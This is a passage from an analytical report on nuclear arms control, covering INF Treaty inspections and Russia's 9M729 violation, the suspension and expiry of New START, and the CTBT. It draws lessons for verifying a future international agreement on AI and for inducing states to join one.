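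Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors at a missile plant in the other's country. The Americans lived at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20, and the Soviets lived at Magna, Utah, where an American company had made the Pershing II. An official history republished by the Federation of American Scientists describes their work. Votkinsk still made permitted missiles, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine to check the railway cars that carried them out. At Magna, the Soviet inspectors patrolled the fence and examined any vehicle whose cargo was large enough to be a missile stage.

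The SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed, posed a harder problem. It travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that the canister might conceal an SS-20. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains that the two missiles gave off different patterns of neutrons, because the SS-25 had one warhead and the SS-20 had three. In the summer of 1989, American inspectors measured both types at Soviet bases, Soviet escorts confirmed the results, and these readings became the benchmark. At later inspections, a canister passed if its reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open it. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random to be opened, whatever its reading.

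The method worked well enough that American and Russian officials reused the equipment under START and New START, according to Sandia Lab News. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the method relied on a physical measurement that experts could check against an agreed standard. They think no test of an AI system would yet win that kind of agreement.

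INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided, although the ban itself had no end date. After that, the parties had to rely on satellites and other remote methods, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. Nelson (2019) argues in *The death of the INF Treaty has lessons for arms control* that the treaty lost value once it stopped supplying information.

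She is probably right, but longer inspections might still have missed the disputed missile. Inspectors could visit only sites the treaty listed, and the resident teams watched plants that had made ballistic missiles. The new weapon was a cruise missile from a different design bureau, Novator.

### How two lawful-looking tests produced a banned missile

The INF Treaty covered only missiles launched from land. A government could build a cruise missile of the same range for ships or aircraft, and could test it on land if the launcher was fixed, used only for tests, and looked different from an operational one.

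*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018, describes how American agencies thought Russia had exploited this rule. Russia first fired the missile, called the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres. An observer could have taken it for a naval missile. Russia then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres, which could have been a test of a permitted short-range weapon. Together, the two series showed Russian engineers that the missile could fly to a banned range and be launched from a vehicle. Novator was also testing similar, lawful missiles at the same site, which provided further cover.

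The short flights didn't make the missile legal. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, regardless of how far it had flown in tests. Once one launcher had fired a banned missile, the treaty also treated every launcher of that type as a launcher of banned missiles. The American arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis thought the missile probably used the same launchers as the Iskander, a short-range system already in service in Russia. If so, every Iskander launcher might be in violation, which he called "a treaty compliance nightmare" (The Moscow Times, 2017).

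An AI agreement could have the same weakness. If it allowed one kind of training run and forbade another that looked identical from outside the data centre, a state could do the forbidden kind and declare it as the permitted kind.

### The accusation and the Russian denials

The United States saw the first tests in 2008 but did not suspect a breach at first. Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior State Department official for arms control, later testified that the government "simply did not know until later in the test series" that the missile was ground-launched. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records her testimony and much of the diplomacy that followed.

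The State Department published its finding in July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* pointed out at the time that the public version identified neither the weapon nor the date of the violation, so outside experts had to guess. Some suspected an older Iskander cruise missile, others a naval missile that Russia had fired from the wrong kind of launcher, and others a new ballistic missile, the RS-26. American officials eventually said it was none of these.

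Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. In November 2017 the United States published the name 9M729, and Russia then acknowledged the missile but said it could not reach 500 kilometres. A year later the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at maximum range in September 2017. A cruise missile can fly a shorter distance than its fuel allows, so the length of one flight is weak evidence of its maximum range.

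Russia's silence about the fixed-launcher tests is more damaging. If the tests had involved a naval missile, Moscow would have had a simple, lawful explanation. There is no public sign that Russian diplomats ever offered it in meetings with the Americans, and Coats said they refused to answer questions about those flights.

At a meeting in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to display the 9M729 missile and demonstrate its range if the United States would show that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and the supporting equipment. Eight days later Russia showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, but American and NATO officials stayed away. The 9M729 was slightly longer than the permitted 9M728, and Russian officers said the extra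 space held a bigger warhead and guidance system.

The objection was fair, since nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at its canister. Still, Washington gave up a chance to ask for data on the missile's weight and fuel capacity in return for access in Romania. Those data would have helped engineers estimate its range, and a Russian refusal to supply them would also have been informative.

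NATO took nearly five years to adopt without qualification the American finding that Russia had violated the treaty. The Obama administration first briefed the allies in January 2014. In December 2017 they affirmed that the United States was complying and urged Russia to address their concerns. As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary general said only that a Russian violation was "the most plausible assessment". The allies adopted the finding on 4 December 2018.

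### Proof that rests on secret intelligence

The United States told Russia more than it told the public. By 2017 it had given Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the Russian designation for the vehicle that carried the launcher. It did not publish the flight data.

The test method helps explain why the violation was hard to prove publicly, as The Diplomat (2018) observed. No single photograph or flight record would have shown a violation, because each test looked lawful on its own. The United States would have had to show that the same missile had flown in both series of tests, which could have revealed how American sensors identify missiles. Coats said Russia kept demanding more information to find out how it had been caught. He may be right, but an innocent government would also have asked for the evidence.

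Other governments therefore had to decide whom to trust. American intelligence had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, so some caution among the allies was reasonable. The secrecy also allowed Russia to deny the charge for years without having to explain any particular piece of evidence.

More evidence has emerged from the war in Ukraine. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Bereziuk's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 9M729 missiles* cites an unnamed Ukrainian official who counted 23 launches since August, in addition to two that Ukraine recorded in 2022. It also cites a military source who said one missile flew more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October. In February 2026 two experts who studied photographs of debris for Reuters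 found strong indications that it came from a 9M729, according to The Jerusalem Post.

A flight of 1,200 kilometres is very hard to reconcile with a maximum range of under 500. However, the distance was reported by a party to the war, and Russia was free to improve the missile after the treaty ended in 2019. Even so, the evidence favours the American account, though it arrived at least six years too late to affect the treaty.

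### Russia's counter-charges

Moscow accused the United States of breaking the treaty in three ways. One accusation concerned the rockets that Washington uses as targets in missile defence tests. Some contained motors from retired long-range missiles, and one type flew about 1,000 kilometres. The treaty restricted only missiles that a party had tested or deployed to deliver weapons, and it expressly allowed parties to use old booster stages for research. The targets never carried warheads, so the charge is weak.

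Russia's argument about armed drones had more support in the treaty's text. The treaty defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, which is also a fair description of a large armed drone. One answer is that a drone releases its weapon and flies home, as an aircraft does, while a cruise missile destroys itself. This is better than the Congressional Research Service's suggestion that drones are not truly unmanned because pilots control them from the ground, which seems strained. The 1987 negotiators were concerned with missiles, and the two governments could have settled the question with an agreed definition.

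The complaint about missile defence sites deserves the most attention. The American base in Romania, which began operating in May 2016, and a later one in Poland use a version of the Mk-41 launcher. On ships, the Mk-41 can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as interceptors. Russia argued that putting the Mk-41 on land made it a banned launcher. The United States replied that the land version lacked the software, fire-control hardware and other equipment needed to fire a Tomahawk. The treaty also covered only launchers for ground-launched missiles, and nobody had fired a Tomahawk from an Mk-41 on land.

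That was an adequate legal defence while the treaty lasted, but Russia could not check it with a satellite. Some arms control agreements require similar systems with different purposes to be visibly different, but the INF Treaty didn't require that here. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a version of the Tomahawk from an Mk-41 on the Californian coast, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The test shows that Moscow's worry was reasonable, though not that the launchers in Romania could have done the same. Each government was asking the other to accept its word about something hidden inside a container.

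None of this excuses the 9M729. Russia was testing the missile eight years before the Romanian base opened.

### Eleven years from the first test to the American exit

| Date | Event | Time since the first tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | The United States observes the first tests | |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration tells members of Congress | About 3 years |
| May 2013 | Washington raises its concerns with Moscow | About 5 years |
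| July 2014 | The State Department publishes its finding | About 6 years |
| November 2016 | The treaty's compliance commission meets | About 8 years |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile | About 8 years |
| December 2017 | Washington announces economic measures and research on its own missile | About 9 years |
| December 2018 | NATO endorses the finding; Washington gives Russia 60 days to comply | About 10 years |
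| August 2019 | The United States leaves the treaty | About 11 years |

Two Republican senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet at first to protect New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010. The published record doesn't show whether it did. American analysts needed time to link the two kinds of test, which could explain the silence up to 2011 but not the further year and a half before American diplomats confronted Russia.

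The two sides also had a forum, the treaty's Special Verification Commission. It met 26 times in the thirteen years of inspections, mostly over practical matters such as how inspectors should work. After 2000 it met only twice, in November 2016 and December 2017. Either side could call a meeting and the other had to attend, so Moscow could have used the commission to press its complaints about drones and launchers.

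Sokov accepts that nobody can know whether the commission would have saved the treaty. It might well have resolved the arguments about drones and the Mk-41, which were over definitions and technical details that the two sides could have discussed in private. The dispute over the 9M729 would have been much harder to resolve, because Russia was denying that the missile existed. But the United States would have lost little by meeting early. Before December 2016 Russia could have quietly cancelled a test programme, whereas afterwards it would have had to destroy missiles that its army was already using.

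In December 2015 Gottemoeller told Congress that diplomacy had some value, because Russia knew its programme had been exposed and had not begun to deploy the missile. Russia began deploying it a year later. James Mattis, the incoming defence secretary, said in early 2017 that the violation gave Russia no "significant military advantage", which helps explain why the United States was slow to penalise Russia. In terms of the earlier inequality, the chance of detection was high, but the penalty was close to zero for nine years.

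Nelson proposes that parties agree in advance on responses that begin almost automatically once a consultative body finds a breach. This would have been difficult under the INF Treaty, because Russia sat on the only such body and would have had to vote against itself. Automatic responses need either a neutral judge or a procedure that a single party can trigger, such as snapback.

President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, citing China's missiles as well as Russia's violation. The exit ended the advantage Russia had from being the only side to ignore the ban. It also ended any legal basis for demanding that Russia destroy the 9M729 missile, so the breach was never repaired. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk is the more hopeful precedent, because Moscow eventually gave it up.

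### Did Russia want out because of China?

The INF Treaty bound the United States and the former Soviet states, while China, Iran, Pakistan and others were free to build the missiles it banned. Russian leaders objected to this imbalance before the 9M729 tests began. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* records that by March 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had sounded out his American counterpart about leaving the treaty. In 2007 Ivanov told the next American defence secretary, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted the missiles to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The same year Russia proposed opening the treaty to every country that had such weapons. The United States supported the idea, but no other state joined.

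This was a real grievance, and Washington came to share it. It explains why Russia might want to leave the treaty, but not why it stayed in and cheated. The INF Treaty had a withdrawal clause much like the NPT's. It required six months' notice, and Russia could plausibly have cited the growth of China's missile force as its reason for leaving. But leaving openly would have freed the United States to build the same missiles and put them in Europe or Asia. Cheating kept the United States bound by the treaty, which Coats believed was Russia's purpose.

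Russia was also concerned about Europe. In 2007 President Putin threatened to leave the treaty over American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. In 2014 Yuriy Baluyevskiy, a former head of the Russian General Staff, said that missiles of this range could target Polish, Romanian and Baltic cities and "cool the heads" of those countries' leaders.

Russia's INF violation is the clearest example in its record that fits the opportunism reading, because Russia cheated secretly while still receiving the treaty's benefits. The United States had destroyed its own missiles and built no replacements, as it had promised under the treaty. The broken-bargain reading also has some support, since the United States had left the ABM Treaty in 2002, only a few years before the 9M729 programme probably began.

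### The moratorium and the deployments that followed

After the United States left the treaty, Putin promised that Russia would not deploy INF-range missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO rejected the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. According to Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, American officials told allies in 2019 that Russia had four battalions of these missiles, and Russia may since have added a fifth.

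Putin's offer of October 2020 was more useful because inspectors could have checked what it claimed. Russia would let them confirm that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for inspections of the American launchers in Romania and Poland. This would have shown only that the missile was absent from one region, not how far it could fly. The United States said it was willing to discuss transparency measures, then broke off talks when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

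Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. The foreign ministry argued that the conditions for keeping it no longer existed and that Western missile deployments directly threatened Russian security, according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*. The ministry pointed to the Typhon, an American ground launcher that the US Army had taken to the Philippines and Australia. The Typhon can fire Tomahawks and uses a variant of the Mk-41, the launcher Russia had complained about for years.

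The American deployments were real, but Russia had hardly observed its own moratorium. It had fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, and three days before the announcement Putin said that serial production had begun. If Ukraine's count is right, Russia had also used the 9M729 in 2022.

The US government says Russia developed the Oreshnik from the RS-26, one of the missiles that outside experts had suspected in 2014. The treaty defined a ballistic missile's range, unlike a cruise missile's, as the longest distance it had flown in a test. Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in May 2012, just over the treaty's upper limit, and then twice to about 2,050 kilometres. The longer flight probably made it a lawful long-range missile under the treaty. American senators had spotted this gap in 1988, before they approved the treaty.

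In December 2025, *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis et al., 2025) used commercial satellite images to identify a likely base for Russia's Oreshnik missile, a former airfield five kilometres from the Russian border, and put the missile's range at around 3,500 kilometres. Days later Russia's defence ministry announced that the Oreshnik had entered active service in Belarus, whose president expected up to ten systems, according to GZH's *Rússia diz que mísseis Oreshnik, com capacidade nuclear, entraram em serviço ativo* (2025). By September 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence chief was describing an Oreshnik brigade there, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*. The INF Treaty would have required Russia to destroy a missile like this in front of American inspectors, but Russia now has no duty even to declare how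 many it has.

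## Russia, New START and the test ban: what remains when a state steps back openly?

Russia hid its breach of the INF Treaty, but it announced each step of its retreat from New START and the nuclear test ban. Each time, it also said which commitments it would still observe. Under New START, it promised to keep to the numerical limits but stopped the measures that let the United States verify its compliance.

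### What each side could see

New START limited each side to 1,550 warheads, counting those mounted on deployed missiles plus one for each deployed heavy bomber, however many bombs it could carry. It also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the last limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of launchers it could quickly deploy.

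Satellite images can show silos, submarines and bombers, but not how many warheads a missile carries. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how the treaty filled that gap. Twice a year, each government declared its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. In between, it notified the other whenever a weapon moved or changed status, for example when a missile went into storage. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, so the other side could track each one over time.

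Inspectors checked these declarations. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, and up to ten could be short-notice visits to bases with deployed weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). The hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, since the inspectors only needed the number.

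Checking one missile per visit sounds weak, but the odds add up. Suppose Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and the inspectors used all ten visits to check missiles at random. Their chance of finding at least one false declaration in a year would be

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent,

and about 88 per cent over two years. If Russia had cheated on only one missile in a hundred, the chance in a year would fall below 10 per cent. The inspections were therefore good at deterring large-scale cheating, the kind that might matter militarily, and poor at catching a handful of extra warheads.

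The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before inspections stopped in March 2020. The treaty allowed the two countries a combined 36 a year, or 324 over its first nine years, so they used nearly every visit they were allowed. They had also exchanged more than 20,000 notifications by the end of 2020.

New START was due to expire in February 2021. In late 2020 the Trump administration offered a short extension if Russia accepted a freeze on all warheads and new measures to verify it. Russia rejected the package, although it said it would accept a one-year freeze if Washington attached no further demands. Two weeks after taking office, President Biden agreed with President Putin on a five-year extension, the only one the treaty allowed.

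### How the inspections stopped

The United States and Russia jointly suspended inspections at the start of the pandemic and began discussing how to resume them in mid-2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. By the time the health risk had eased, Russia had invaded Ukraine. In August 2022 Moscow barred inspections at all its facilities under the treaty, citing a provision in the protocol. It complained that Western sanctions, visa rules and closed airspace made it hard for Russian inspectors to reach the United States, while American inspectors faced no such obstacle. Washington replied that its sanctions did not prevent Russian inspectors from travelling.

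Diplomats could probably have resolved the dispute if it had only been about flights and visas. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which dealt with practical disputes, was due to meet in Cairo in late November 2022, but Russia called off the meeting at short notice. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in breach of its duty to allow inspections. By then Russia was openly linking inspections to the war. Its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, responded to the finding that there could be "no progress on arms control" until the United States gave up its policy of inflicting a strategic defeat on Russia, according to the Arms Control Association.

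### The suspension of February 2023

Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START on 21 February 2023, in his annual address to parliament. He objected that the treaty left out the nuclear weapons of Britain and France. Ukrinform's *Russia suspends participation in New START treaty* reported that he also said the West wanted to inflict a strategic defeat on Russia, and accused it of involvement in attacks on air bases that housed Russia's nuclear bombers. Ukraine had struck one such base, Engels, in December 2022. Iran later made a similar complaint about inspectors and bombing.

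New START's preamble recognised a link between offensive weapons and missile defences, and the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) accuses Washington of ignoring it. But the treaty put no cap on missile interceptors, so building more of them was not a breach.

Russia had better grounds for complaint over converted weapons. To get below the limits, the United States had disabled 56 missile tubes on its submarines and converted 41 B-52 bombers to non-nuclear use. Moscow said it could not confirm that these changes were irreversible. It still counted these tubes and bombers, along with four silos that Washington had reclassified as training facilities, and said the United States was 101 launchers and bombers over the limit. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million for work on reopening the submarine tubes, to begin after the treaty expired,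 according to the Federation of American Scientists. This gives the Russian complaint some substance but does not prove a violation, because the tubes could not launch missiles while the treaty was in force and reopening them would probably take months or years.

Russia's foreign ministry argued that these American actions were a "material breach", the legal term for a violation serious enough to let the other side suspend a treaty. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and said Russia was still bound by all its obligations.

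On the day of the speech, the ministry promised to observe the numerical limits until February 2026 and to keep giving advance notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. It also said the suspension was reversible. The next day, Deputy Foreign Minister Ryabkov said the limits and the launch notices were "enough" to keep the situation predictable, according to TASS.

| Measure | Before the suspension | After February 2023 | After February 2026 |
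|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on warheads, missiles and bombers | Legally binding | Both governments said they would observe them | Russia says it observes them while the US does; Washington has made no promise |
| On-site inspections | Up to 18 a year each; none since March 2020 | None | No right to inspect |
| Declarations of warhead numbers | Twice a year | Russia stopped; the US withheld its own in response | None |
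| Notifications of changes | Whenever a weapon moved or changed status | Russia stopped in February 2023, the US in June | None |
| Data from missile test flights | Up to five launches a year | None | None |
| Advance notice of missile launches | Required by the 1988 agreement | Russia promised to continue | The 1988 agreement did not expire with New START |

The United States responded in two stages, both of which it described as lawful countermeasures. In March 2023 it stopped giving Russia its detailed data, and on 1 June it began withholding notifications about the location and status of its weapons. It also revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. In May it still published its warhead total, hoping Russia would do the same, but Russia did not. The countermeasures did not restore any of the information the United States had lost.

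### Did Russia stay within the limits?

Russia's declared total of deployed warheads was already close to the limit of 1,550 when the declarations stopped. It reported 1,474 in March 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, and 1,549 that September. Such totals fluctuated as submarines went in and out of repair, so the increase was not evidence of a build-up. But Russia was now so close to the limit that loading a single missile could take it over.

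As a result, the State Department reported that the United States could not determine whether Russia had stayed under the warhead limit throughout 2022. In its report on 2024, the department had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but thought Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number at times. It called this a serious concern but found that Russia's violations of the treaty did not threaten American national security. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it was keeping to the limits and declined to discuss the American doubts.

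The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), whose study of violations set out the opportunism reading, finds the phrase "a small number" absurd and asks how Washington could know the size of an excess it could no longer monitor. The objection is fair for a small excess but much weaker for a large one. To add hundreds of warheads, crews would have to open many missiles at bases that American satellites watch, and submarines would have to return to port. The State Department also acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact total, and the odds calculated above support this.

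On the available evidence, Russia probably kept to the limits in substance for at least the first two years of the suspension, but outsiders have only its word that it did not exceed them by a few dozen warheads.

### The offer to keep the limits, and the American reply

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. He offered no inspections or data. In October President Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but his administration never formally replied. In January 2026 he told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", and said he wanted a better agreement that might include other countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026).

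New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign ministry said neither side was bound any longer, even by its political promises. Six days later Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits for as long as the United States did, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

Accounts differ on whether Washington agreed to anything in return. American and Russian officials, meeting in Abu Dhabi as the treaty expired, reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed the discussion, and Kommersant later wrote that the two countries had agreed to it. But Antiwar.com's *State Department Official* reports that Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said in February that he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" on the limits. Neither president announced a deal, so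 the talks probably ended without one.

Washington objected to what New START left out. Thomas DiNanno, Yeaw's superior, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty didn't cover, put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". He also wanted to address the growth of China's arsenal. Trump had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, but his officials proposed talks among several countries. China refused to join because its arsenal is much smaller, with more than 600 warheads compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. It urged Washington to accept the Russian offer.

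These are reasonable aims for a new treaty but weak reasons for refusing a one-year pause while negotiators worked on it. A better reason would have been that the United States could not check Russia's promise, although it had faced the same uncertainty since 2023 and judged the risk tolerable.

The end of New START also removed some less visible protections. The treaty had forbidden each side to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Several duties that the US Senate had imposed on the American government for the life of the treaty also lapsed. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, these included an annual report on how the treaty was working and an annual certification that American satellites were good enough to monitor Russia. The public will probably learn less about Russia's forces as a result.

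### From expiry to Shenzhen

By August 2026 Russia said it was still observing the limits, but a source in its foreign ministry told Kommersant that no talks were under way and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. On 28 September Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday", because a replacement would take a long time to negotiate (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Three weeks later Ryabkov told RIA Novosti that he saw no basis for resuming the dialogue.

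Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of all three countries' leaders. In a joint declaration they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date for it and did not mention negotiations to reduce their arsenals. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi also proposed a crisis communication channel, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*.

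The sentence about nuclear war dates from a meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. Russia and the other four recognised nuclear powers had also endorsed it in January 2022, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats. The promise of a dialogue was more substantial, but Ryabkov played it down the next day, telling Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well. He added that Russia had held for many years that nuclear risks could not be separated from everything else that affects strategic stability.

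### A test ban that never took effect

The 44 countries that must ratify the CTBT all had nuclear reactors and took part in the final negotiations. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing, and any one of those nine countries can keep the treaty out of force. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification but remains a signatory. Few delegations in 1996 can have expected the United States to be among the countries holding up the treaty, since it had pushed hard for it and was the first to sign. But in October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification, which needed 67 votes.

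Russia ratified the test ban treaty in 2000 and waited 23 years for the United States to do the same. In October 2023 Putin suggested that Russia could "mirror" the American position. Parliament approved the revocation with no votes against, and he signed it on 2 November. Russia remained a signatory and promised to keep running the 32 monitoring facilities that the treaty assigns to its territory. It also said it would not test unless the United States did.

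The legal change was small. Until a treaty takes effect, countries that have signed it are supposed to avoid acts that would defeat its purpose, whether or not they have ratified it. A nuclear test would be such an act. Russia withdrew its ratification but kept roughly the same obligation as the United States, which is what Putin said he wanted. In March 2026 Lavrov still blamed the treaty's failure to take effect on the missing American ratification, according to Gazeta.ru. That is only partly true, because even if the United States ratified, the treaty would still need ratification by Russia and seven other countries.

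The monitoring stations are the most useful thing Russia kept, though it has not always let them work. In August 2019, an accident during the recovery of a nuclear-powered missile killed several people at a Russian naval test range on the White Sea. Within days, several Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles stopped sending data, and Ryabkov said that sharing the data was voluntary. The stations later came back online. Although the accident had nothing to do with nuclear testing, it showed that a host government can switch off a sensor on its own soil when the readings might be embarrassing.

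### Accusations of secret tests

The CTBT bans any nuclear explosion but doesn't define one. The five recognised nuclear powers say they accept a "zero-yield" standard, which rules out even a tiny self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists may still compress plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as no such reaction starts. An experiment that slightly exceeded this limit might release energy equal to a few kilograms of TNT, far too little for distant sensors to detect. In 2020 the State Department alleged that Russia had carried out experiments that violated the zero-yield standard, but it published no evidence, and Moscow denied the charge.

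On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say whether he meant explosions, and a few days later his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve any. Trump then claimed that Russia and China were testing secretly underground. On 5 November Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests.

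The United States made a more specific accusation in February 2026, against China. DiNanno said in his Geneva speech that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, using a method that muffles the shock waves. China denied it. The organisation that runs the test ban's monitoring network said it had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for it to identify the cause. In August Yeaw said suspected Chinese testing justified American preparations to resume explosive tests, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*.

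If the CTBT were in force, a party to the treaty could address this kind of dispute by requesting an on-site inspection of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Inspectors could look for radioactive gas and other traces of an underground explosion. The United States can't request an inspection in China or Russia, partly because it has not ratified the treaty.

### Leverage, or less intrusion?

Russia's conduct under New START has two plausible explanations. One is that Moscow withheld verification, which Washington valued, to win concessions on Ukraine and other matters. The other is that it wanted to keep the treaty's limits, which served its interests, without the inspections and disclosures that came with them.

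If Russia was seeking leverage, it should have attached demands to the inspections and been willing to restore inspections once it got something in return. The first prediction holds up well. Russia's conditions for resuming the treaty included an end to American support for Ukraine, and Antonov and Ryabkov both tied arms control to American policy as a whole. Ryabkov has objected for years to "compartmentalization", the practice of negotiating on nuclear weapons separately from other disputes. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), interpreted the suspension at the time as an attempt to extract concessions by threatening an arms race. Russia's willingness to restore inspections remains untested, because Washington never offered what Russia asked for while Biden was in office, and the war has continued under Trump.

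If Russia mainly wanted less intrusion, we would expect it to prefer limits without verification even when it was trying to please Washington. Its September 2025 offer fits this prediction closely. Putin did not include inspections, even though they would have made the offer more attractive and Trump was much friendlier to Moscow than Biden had been. Russia took a similar position in 2020, well before the full-scale war in Ukraine, when it was willing to freeze its warheads but not to accept new checks on them.

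The limits seem to suit Russia. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that without them Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could add up to 400 on land and, realistically, 400 to 500 at sea. Both could also load hundreds of weapons onto bombers. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators in February 2026 that Russia might pull ahead at first in a race to add warheads. But PISM thinks Russia would find a long race harder to afford than the United States would, because its economy is weaker and already burdened by war and sanctions.

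Parts of Russia's record suggest that it will admit inspectors when it gets comparable access in return and is not at war. It hosted them for nine years under New START, offered inspections in Kaliningrad in October 2020 in exchange for access to American missile defence sites, and agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty with every inspection right intact. Since 2022, American inspectors would have been visiting Russian bases while their government gave Ukraine intelligence. That gave Moscow a security reason to keep them out, whatever it hoped to gain over Ukraine by doing so.

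Russia's wish for leverage therefore explains its demands and timing fairly well, while its wish for less intrusion better explains what it kept and dropped. The test ban fits neither explanation well, because Russia kept the monitoring stations, which are a form of outside scrutiny, and asked for nothing in exchange for its ratification. Its aim there seems to have been equal status with the United States.

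Russia's response to later American proposals could help separate the two motives. In *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, Albertson (2026) argues that a new treaty should put inspections and information ahead of numerical limits, the reverse of what Putin offered. If Russia accepted such a treaty in return for concessions on Ukraine, that would strongly support the leverage explanation. The Federation of American Scientists describes a less intrusive option, in which each country would make its launchers and bombers easier for the other's satellites to count. If Russia mainly objects to inspectors on its soil, it could agree to this during the war. But satellites would verify the number of launchers, not warheads, and Russia was closest to the limit on warheads.

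## What could induce these states to join an AI agreement

Russia might prefer a treaty that kept inspectors off its soil, but it would still need a reason to sign. Russia, Iran and North Korea signed nuclear agreements in return for some mix of material benefits, relief from pressure, security assurances and equal status with a rival. An AI agreement could offer a version of each, and the value of these inducements would depend heavily on who could withdraw them.

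| Inducement | Example from the nuclear cases | What an AI agreement could offer | Who could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material benefit | Reactors and fuel oil for North Korea | Access to chips, cloud computing or models | The supplier, except for chips and model files already delivered |
| Relief from pressure | Sanctions relief for Iran | Looser sanctions and export controls | Mainly the US president |
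| Security assurances | American nuclear weapons left South Korea before the North accepted safeguards | A pledge not to attack declared data centres | Any government able to attack them |
| Equal status | The same limits and inspection rights for Moscow and Washington | A seat and a vote in the governing body | The other members, or a powerful state that ignored the body |

### Chips, cloud access and models

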